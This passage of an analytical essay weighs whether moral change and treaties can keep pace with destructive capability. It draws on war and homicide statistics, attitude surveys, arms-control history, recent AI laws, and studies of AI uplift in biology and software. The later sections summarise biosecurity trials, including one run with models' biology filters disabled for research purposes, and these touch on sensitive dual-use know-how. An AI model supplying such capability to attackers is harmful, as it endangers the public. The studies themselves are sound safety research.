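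The murder rate fell by 38% in three years, from 6.6 in 2022. Homicides had jumped by 29% in 2020. Experts interviewed by The Pew Charitable Trusts suggested reasons for the recent fall, including federal money for local services, police work focused on the most violent groups, and community programmes that calm disputes, but none could say how much each had contributed. Americans' characters can hardly have become much worse in 2020 and much better by 2025, so circumstances must explain most of the rise and fall.

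Better medicine may also make the decline in American violence look larger than it is. Hoffman, in *Have Americans Become Less Violent Since 1980?*, adjusts the homicide rate for improvements in trauma care and finds that much of the apparent decline disappears. The FBI's figures give this some support, because the rate of aggravated assault was higher in 2025 than in 2013, 2014 or 2015, although the murder rate was lower. But robbery has fallen by two thirds since 2006, and trauma care doesn't explain that. *Record Low Crime Rates Are Real, Not Just Reporting Bias* also argues that the long decline is real, while acknowledging that the national survey of crime victims shows a smaller recent fall than the police figures do. Americans have probably become less violent over the past few decades, but by less than the murder rate suggests.

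### War in 2025

War has been getting worse. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden run the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the leading source of data on organised violence. Its summary of the results for 2025, *UCDP*, counts 65 conflicts with a government on at least one side, the most since the record began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle, UCDP's threshold for a war.

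The number of conflicts is a poor measure of violence, because one country can be involved in several. The 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) attributes five each to Israel and Myanmar.

UCDP sorts the deaths into three categories, which OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) explains with recent examples:

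| Category | Who kills whom | Example | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | A government fights another government or an armed group | Ukraine | about 153,000 |
| Non-state conflict | Armed groups fight each other | Mexican drug cartels | about 14,500 |
| One-sided violence | A government or armed group kills civilians | Tanzania's crackdown on protesters | about 76,500 |

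Deaths in the three categories add up to about 244,000, which fits Uppsala's total of 244,600 and the rounded 245,000 in the press release from PRIO, which analyses the same data. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, confusingly calls all 245,000 deaths "battle-related", although nearly a third were killings of civilians in one-sided violence. Rustad's abstract on PRIO's website gives a total of more than 255,000, which does not match the three categories, so 245,000 is the safer figure.

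PRIO calls 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989, while Uppsala calls it the second deadliest since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. According to the German broadcaster DW, only 1994 and 2021 were worse, so both rankings can be right.

The totals for earlier years have also changed. *Organized violence 1989–2023, and the prevalence of organized crime groups* (Davies, Engström and colleagues, 2024) reported 310,000 deaths for 2022, which would make that year deadlier than 2025. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg put 2024 at almost 160,000, but PRIO now gives 188,000. UCDP has probably revised both years as more information came in, and it may revise 2025 as well. A separate count by the monitoring group ACLED is similar, with around 244,700 deaths in the twelve months to mid-November 2025 (*Raleigh Report December 2025*, 2025).

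The increase since 2024 came entirely from one-sided violence, meaning attacks on civilians. Such attacks killed about 62,000 more people than in the previous year, mainly because of massacres in Sudan. Total deaths rose by about 57,000, so combined deaths in the other two categories fell slightly. Rustad notes, however, that state-based conflicts killed more people in the past five years than in the twenty years before 2021.

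In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 245,000 deaths is about 3 per 100,000. Even in such a bad year for war, the average person's risk of dying in organised violence was lower than an American's risk of being murdered.

### A few wars do most of the killing

Russia's war in Ukraine caused about 62% of the world's battle deaths in 2025. Deaths over the past two centuries were similarly concentrated in a small share of wars. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) uses a list of 570 wars from 1816 to 2007 that killed an average of about 80,000 people each. Fewer than 9% of them killed more than that.

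A distribution is heavy-tailed if extremely large values are rare but much more common than they would be on a bell curve. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law, which is one such distribution, with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would see a great many tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out.

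Under a power law, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to

x^(−α)

where a smaller α means that huge wars are less rare. Clauset estimates that α is about 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. It follows that wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about three times as many deaths overall, and the total depends mostly on whether one of the very largest wars happens to fall within the period.

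Decades without a war as deadly as the Second World War are weak evidence that the world has become safer. Clauset estimates that such a war should happen about once every 161 years if the risk of war has not changed since 1823. The chance of going 80 years without one would then be about 60%.

### Tests that find no clear decline

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, looks for a trend in conflicts over the past 2,000 years. A power law with α as low as 1.53 has an infinite average, which is impossible for war deaths because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data using world population as the upper limit, then applied extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events.

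Cirillo and Taleb found that the true average death toll of large conflicts is probably much higher than the recorded average, since the worst possible conflicts are unlikely to have happened yet. They also found no trend in the time between large conflicts. Many ancient death tolls are little better than guesses, but Cirillo and Taleb checked how errors in them would affect the results.

Clauset used a shorter but better record of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, as the deadliest quarter did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or about one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, which looks like a big improvement.

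To test whether chance could explain the relative peace after 1940, Clauset kept each war's start date but gave the war a size drawn at random from the whole list. He repeated this many times and looked for stretches at least as peaceful. About 62% of the simulated histories contained one, even though the simulations assumed that war had not changed. He also found that a burst of violence like the one from 1914 to 1939 would occur about 11% of the time.

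Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the lower post-war rate of large wars would have to continue for about another 100 years after 2003 to count as a real change by the usual statistical standard. If no large wars happened at all, it would take a few decades less, but the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, and if that change is real, it has already saved a great many lives. The test needs more than 150 years to detect such an improvement, so its failure to detect one is not evidence that none has happened. Clauset accepts this, and says only that the underlying risk cannot have changed dramatically.

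In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined separately how often states fight and how deadly their wars become. He measured how often states used force against each other relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought. By that measure, conflict became less common only after the Cold War ended, more than four decades after 1945, when the long peace is usually said to have begun. He found no lasting decline in the deadliness of wars over two centuries, and concluded that a war, once begun, is about as likely as ever to become enormous.

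### Studies that find a change

Other researchers have found signs of a change after the 1940s, usually by looking for a changepoint, a date after which the sizes of wars seem to follow a different pattern. Van Weezel summarises several such studies. One identified 1950 and 1965 as possible changepoints for wars between states, and others that included more kinds of war also pointed to about 1950. One of these broader studies also found possible changepoints in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. So many candidates suggest that the method can find a break fairly easily, and it is bound to favour a date just after the largest war on record.

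Van Weezel's own test includes civil wars. For each possible changepoint, he used the wars before that date to predict the share of wars above a certain size, then updated the prediction using the wars after it. He took it as evidence of decline if the updated share was usually lower. With raw death counts, the average probability of a decline never exceeded 37%. When he divided each war's deaths by world population, the probability passed 66%, his threshold for calling a decline likely, and the best date for the change was 1947.

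Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count deaths or deaths per person. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone is equally relevant to every war, as if doubling Canada's population should make a war in Yemen deadlier. Population has grown so much since 1823 that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline. But if eight billion people fight about as many wars of about the same size as one billion did, something has made the average person safer, and raw counts don't show this. Clauset says he cannot explain why the number and size of wars have stayed so stable.

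Deaths per person are the better guide to an individual's safety, and perhaps to how warlike people are on average. But the chance that the next war is a catastrophe depends more on how large wars can get, which population growth does not limit.

*Is War in Decline?* (2025), a survey in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, concludes that wars between great powers have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily done so. It also questions one of the main explanations for a decline, arguing that international norms, laws and institutions have changed how governments talk about war more than whether they fight. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to restrain states through norms, though the survey leaves open whether norms could come to influence whether governments fight. Clauset's and van Weezel's statistical studies cannot settle whether war has declined, because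 their data stop in 2003 and 2007, well before the recent increase.

### Low homicide in a century of world wars

The twentieth century had the lowest homicide rate in Eisner's series, but it also had both world wars. Homicide depends on how millions of people handle quarrels, while war depends on what a few leaders decide and whether others obey them. People who control their tempers and follow rules may make good soldiers as well as good neighbours.

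The fall in homicide is good evidence that people's readiness to retaliate is not fixed. Eisner found that violent offenders have been mostly young men for centuries, but young men now commit far less violence. The decline was especially steep among elites and in fights between men in public. In fourteenth-century England, male students were among the most frequent killers, and most killers escaped punishment. Male students today have much the same biology, but they live under effective courts and have different ideas about how to respond to an insult. We cannot tell from the figures how much people's character changed and how much they were simply better restrained, though the rapid swings in American homicide show that circumstances alone can greatly change the level of violence.

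A decline in violence only partly weakens Persson and Savulescu's case. They worry mainly about indifference to distant and future people, and a society could have no murders and still be indifferent to them.

The record of war is even weaker evidence about people's dispositions. If large wars have become rarer, leaders may have become more humane, or they may fear nuclear retaliation. If the risk of large wars has not changed, people may still have become more peaceful, but more destructive weapons may have roughly offset the effect.

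Neither record measures the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack had been 0.1% throughout, the chance of 80 years without one would have been about 92%, and at 1% it would have been about 45%. The absence of attacks therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, even though the two figures imply very different chances of an attack over the next few centuries.

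There is no record of violence from weapons that do not exist yet. Clauset's power law describes wars that states fought between 1823 and 2003 with the armies and weapons of that time, and a pathogen released by a small group would not belong to that pattern. The number of people able to make such a pathogen could grow from ten to ten thousand without changing the figures for homicide or war until one of them used it.

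## How long moral and institutional change has taken

Homicide in western Europe took centuries to fall, which would be far too slow if a new weapon were ten years away. Some attitudes have changed much faster. The share of Americans who wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). That is an average rise of about 1.7 percentage points a year. The change is moral progress if the standard is inclusiveness, though many religious conservatives would call it decline.

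Support for same-sex marriage has since slipped six points, to 65%. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports a four-point margin of error for the latest poll, so a six-point gap between two such polls is only slightly more than chance might produce. But the fall among Republicans, from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, is too large to be chance. Their views on the morality of same-sex relations have roughly returned to where they were between 2005 and 2014.

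An institution can protect a moral change for a while after public opinion starts to turn against it, as American law has done for same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court required every state to recognise same-sex marriages in 2015, and in 2025 it declined a request to overturn that ruling. Lawmakers in at least 11 states recently proposed bans, but most of the bills made no progress.

### Prejudice since 2007

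People may tell a pollster what they think they ought to say. Psychologists therefore also use the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words and pictures by pressing keys. Someone gets a higher score for anti-gay bias if they sort faster when the same key is used for gay people and bad words than when it is used for gay people and good words. Researchers still argue about what one person's score means, but averages over thousands of people are more reliable.

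Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million tests that Americans took on one website between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias, which people report themselves, fell on every topic, from 22% for age to 98% for race. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality and by about a quarter for race and skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight.

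In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 to the same project and found that the earlier trend had reversed and bias had increased on every topic they measured. Some of their average scores are below, with zero meaning no preference for either group. The implicit and explicit scores use different scales.

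| Measure | 2007 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Implicit, race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Implicit, age | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, sexuality | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Explicit, race | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The reversal is small beside the earlier fall. Explicit race bias rose by 79% in three or four years, but this was a change of 0.03 on a seven-point scale. In 2021 conservatives preferred White people by 0.17 on average and liberals preferred Black people by 0.14. These preferences largely cancelled out, so an average near zero doesn't mean that most people have no preference. The respondents were volunteers, about two thirds of them women and most of them college-educated. The researchers reweighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant over time, but this cannot make volunteers representative of the country.

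The age pattern of the reversal is more worrying than its size. Implicit anti-gay bias rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among the youngest respondents, whose age group had previously led the decline, and only from 0.26 to 0.27 among older ones. The earlier trend implied that overall bias would fall by another 44% between 2021 and 2024, but it rose by 9%. Long extrapolations from such trends therefore indicate little more than that change is slow. One example is the estimate, published by SPSP, a society of psychologists, that stereotypes linking men with careers and women with family would take at least 134 years to disappear.

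Outside the United States the evidence is mixed. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) used similar tests from 1.4 million people in 33 countries and found that explicit bias fell on all five topics they studied between 2009 and 2019. But the World Values Survey, which has covered 76 countries at intervals since 1981, shows national values moving apart, especially on tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The divergence slowed in later rounds, but national values show no sign of converging, and a treaty on dangerous technology would need the support of countries with widely differing values.

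### Changing minds and replacing generations

Public opinion can shift without anyone changing their mind, because old people die and young people with different views grow up. Researchers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in a given period. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that in 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of people born before 1928 and 25% of the youngest adults. Nearly half a century later, a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, but opinion within each of those cohorts had barely moved.

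Moral change is slow when it depends on new generations replacing old ones. If a society began raising every newborn to have perfect values, the first of them would become adults after 18 years. Twenty years after that, assuming adult life lasts about 60 years, they would still make up only a third of adults, and few would be running governments.

Researchers separate the two processes using surveys that put the same question to new samples over many years. They estimate how much the average answer changes per year of birth, and how much it changes per survey year among people born at the same time. Multiplying the first estimate by the rise in respondents' average birth year gives the part of the change due to replacement. Multiplying the second by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the part due to people changing their minds.

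Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to the American General Social Survey. The share of people who thought same-sex relations "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Changes within cohorts contributed about 27 points and replacement about 17. (The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to an uneven trend.) The balance varied greatly over time:

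| Period | Change within cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points | +8.2 points |

Before 1991 the two processes almost cancelled out, so overall opinion seemed not to move even though younger cohorts were already more tolerant. Rapid change came only when people of all ages began to change their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons, including more contact with openly gay people, a debate that shifted from religion to civil rights, and legalisation itself, but they cannot tell from their method which mattered most. They also cannot fully separate the effects of age from those of survey year and birth year, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year.

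Interviewing the same people repeatedly gives better evidence. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models. In the first, people start from their last answer and update it, so a change tends to persist:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the second, each person has a settled disposition, and events push them away from it only briefly:

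answer now = settled disposition + temporary influences

Kiley and Vaisey tested whether people who change their answer to a question, for example from "agree" to "disagree", keep the new answer or drift back to the old one. They used 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from 2006 to 2014, and for most of them a model in which people drift back fitted better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and on high-profile issues and public behaviour.

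This supports Persson and Savulescu's view that adults' dispositions are hard to shift, but not their emphasis on biology, since the settled views often came from upbringing. Longer studies weaken this result slightly. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six long-running panels from five countries and found that people do change lastingly over their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

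Same-sex marriage is therefore a poor guide to how fast attitudes usually change. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* finds that most attitudes hardly changed in most countries. American views on abortion have swung back and forth since the 1980s with little difference between generations, according to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*. Accepting same-sex marriage also requires no sacrifice from most people, but giving up a weapon that a rival keeps may require a large one.

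### Cooperation between strangers

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring the dispositions that matter for weapons, because they put people's own interests at stake. In a social dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American social dilemma studies from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants. It tested the common belief that cooperation had declined and found a slight increase.

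*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a similar analysis of 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019, found a larger rise in cooperation in less time. Cooperation rose in both countries as they became richer and more urban, but so many other things changed in those decades that the correlation is weak evidence about the causes.

The American result offers some reassurance that people have not become more selfish, but little beyond that. The players were mostly students, the stakes were usually small, and the experiments could not include anyone who wanted to destroy the group. The slight improvement over 61 years is also far too slow to offset a doubling of capable attackers every two years, which would require the chance that any one of them attacks to fall by 29% a year.

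### Footbinding and tipping points

Some practices survive centuries of criticism and then disappear within a generation. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah tried to explain why in *The Honor Code* (2010), using duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade as examples. The moral arguments against these practices were familiar long before the practices ended. He argues that each practice collapsed when people came to see it as a source of shame.

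Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years. Critics objected as early as the thirteenth century, and the Manchu emperors tried and failed to ban footbinding in the 1660s. In the 1890s reformers began to argue that the custom disgraced China in the eyes of the world. Kang Youwei, a scholar who wanted to modernise the state, told the emperor in 1898 that foreigners ridiculed the Chinese for footbinding more than for anything else. In Appiah's account, families had kept up the custom for the sake of their honour, and concern for the nation's honour now gave people a reason to abandon it.

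The political scientist Gerry Mackie described how Chinese families came to abandon footbinding. A family that stopped when others did not risked leaving its daughter unmarriageable. Reformers therefore founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, which gave the daughters a supply of potential husbands. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, 99% of girls born before 1890 had bound feet, and none born after 1919 did.

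In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give reformers less credit for ending foot-binding. Drawing on interviews with elderly village women, they argue that binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it ended when factory cloth made this work worthless. Shame and economics could both have contributed. If Bossen and Gates are mostly right, reformers who copy the campaign against foot-binding would be copying the less important cause of its decline.

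Footbinding took about 250 years to end after the failed imperial ban, but the change itself took only about 30. Why the practice lasted the other 220 years matters for whether AI could speed up moral change. Ignorance of the pain was not the reason, since every mother who bound her daughter's feet had felt it herself.

Damon Centola and colleagues created a sudden change of this kind in the laboratory. Their *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes ten online groups whose members, paired up in each round, proposed names for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, the researchers added people who had secretly agreed to insist on another. The old name survived when these people made up less than about 25% of the group, but at about 25% or more, most of the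 other players switched.

Choosing a name for a photograph differs from setting weapons policy in important ways. The players did not care which name won. Once others had switched, a player lost nothing by switching too and gained nothing by keeping the old name, but a state that keeps its weapons while its rivals disarm gains a great deal. The players were also equals, whereas a quarter of the world's governments may have no influence over the few that own the weapons.

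The treaty banning nuclear weapons has been something like a test of whether moral and institutional change can restrain destructive capability. In July 2017, 122 states, more than 60% of the members of the United Nations, voted to adopt it. It came into force in January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Appeals to honour may not persuade nuclear-armed states to disarm either, because some governments and many of their citizens regard nuclear weapons as a mark of national greatness.

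### From warning to treaty

The ozone treaty is the usual example of a fast response. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989, about fourteen and a half years after the warning. The original terms only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended nearly all production in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost eighty years after the signing, though the treaty has already prevented a great deal of damage.

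The danger of nuclear weapons became public knowledge in August 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, 24 and a half years after the danger became known. Five states had tested nuclear weapons by then. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the expense of building a bomb.

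Governments recognised the danger of biological weapons in 1925, when the Geneva Protocol banned their use in war but not their manufacture. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and keeping them, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, almost 50 years after the Protocol.

These lags depend heavily on the starting date. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol was in force less than four years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about seven and a half years to enter into force, counting from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The Biological Weapons Convention took a little over five, counting from November 1969, when President Nixon renounced the weapons. So governments have needed roughly four to seven years once they were frightened or had decided they could do without a weapon. The rest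 of the delay came mostly from getting them to that point, and faster drafting would not have shortened it much.

### When rules fail or expire

A response lag ends only when an effective rule is in force, so the 50-year figure for biological weapons is too low. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors, but during the 1970s it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force.

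The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. CFCs are easier to police because they accumulate in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Norms have sometimes restrained states where no treaty did. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. It did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, against enemies that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and she finds that leaders increasingly considered such weapons unacceptable. Public support for this taboo may be shallow. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino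 published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

Arms control agreements can also expire. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, came into force in February 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Treaties protect only while they bind the states that matter, so the steady growth in the number signed since 1945 would overstate how much protection exists now.

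### AI rules by the same measure

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow regulation the pacing problem. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) links it to a dilemma named after David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change early on, when its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are obvious it is too entrenched to change easily. The paper depicts AI as advancing exponentially and oversight as advancing linearly. The history of treaties looks less regular, with decades of very little activity followed by a few busy years.

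Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might pursue goals their makers did not really want, but 30 May 2023 is a more useful starting date for measuring how long today's AI laws have taken. On that day, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The lags in the table run from that date to the month when each law's main duties apply.

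| Rule | Start of the count | Agreed or signed | Duties apply | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1945 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | June 1925 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 50 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | May 2023 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 2.2 |
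| California SB 53 | May 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2.6 |
| New York RAISE Act | May 2023 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 3.6 |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | May 2023 | July 2026 | 2028 | at least 4.6 |

AI laws have passed much faster than the treaties did, but they were easier to pass, because a parliament doesn't need the consent of its country's rivals and the laws require much less. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours. These duties could help regulators notice a danger sooner, but they don't ban companies from building dangerous systems the way the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from building biological weapons. The Illinois law goes further and is the first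 state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The EU's AI Act shows how long a law can take to go from proposal to working rules, and how much can change in the meantime. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add some after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Those for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like these and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duties for uses like hiring and credit decisions would start more than six and a half years after the first draft.

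It is too early to measure the effect of any of these laws on the risk of catastrophe. California's has been in force for less than a year, and a rise in reported incidents could mean either that AI has become more dangerous or that companies are reporting incidents more honestly.

The international efforts of autumn 2026 have so far produced only announcements. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After a further meeting in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

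On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The three treaties in the table took between 15 and 36 months to come into force after states began signing them. If governments signed the compact as a binding treaty at the end of 2027, at that pace it would come into force between spring 2029 and the end of 2030. However, G20 agreements are usually political declarations, which are not legally binding.

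## How fast destructive capability is growing and spreading

An AI treaty that came into force by 2030 would be quick by the standards of arms control. Whether it would be quick enough depends on how fast people are gaining new ways to do harm, and that rate varies enormously between nuclear weapons, biology and software. Causing a disaster with any of them takes knowledge, materials, practical skill and someone willing to do it. AI mostly supplies knowledge and, in software, labour, so it does most to spread a capability when those are what people lack.

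### Nuclear weapons

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number at 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of more than 80%. The total is still shrinking, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which hold the warheads available for use, grew by about 130 in a year to 9,745. All nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals, and SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles.

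The danger from nuclear weapons has probably fallen much less than the number of warheads has. A war that used a tenth of today's stockpile would still involve almost a thousand nuclear explosions.

Knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons spread early. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and in less than three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Sixty years later few states have the bomb, largely because the plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium are expensive and hard to hide. Other governments usually have years to respond with inspections, sanctions or air strikes. An AI system that made enrichment much cheaper or easier to conceal would therefore be far more dangerous than one that explained bomb design perfectly, which would change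 little.

### Biology

Materials are a much weaker barrier in biology, and some of the basic tools have become far cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and roughly $500 in 2022. The price of making DNA to order has also fallen a lot, though more slowly. These lower prices help people who track outbreaks and develop vaccines, but also anyone who might want to start an epidemic.

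AI has also made the knowledge easier to get. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. They still did worse than the AI models alone, so their involvement apparently lowered the models' performance.

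The largest test of practical laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, both groups used a harmless virus to work through tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

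Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6%). Growing cells was the easiest of the three, and 69% of people with AI succeeded at it, compared with 55% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People can learn the theory of sterile technique from text, but watching someone do it seems to help more.

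This is weaker evidence of safety than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI to finish and 40% of those with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A smaller trial of ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025 also found no significant difference. Both trials used models that are now far behind the best.

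Neither trial tested experts, who can already do the laboratory work and are better at spotting mistakes. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, though not on carrying it out. Those using its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have stopped them working. The results still suggest that the first people AI makes dangerous may be those who already had most of the necessary knowledge and skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also notes that how much AI helps may depend on what users already know.

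AI companies now run small tests of this kind before releasing models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which the company Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Beam gave novices less help in planning to rebuild a dangerous virus. This comparison is a sensible way to judge whether one more release adds to the danger, but it can't show that the help already available is safe. Again, nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

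### Software

AI should spread destructive capability fastest in software, since an attacker needs little besides knowledge, time and a computer. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had slightly fewer, but still about twice the 48,150 it recorded in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

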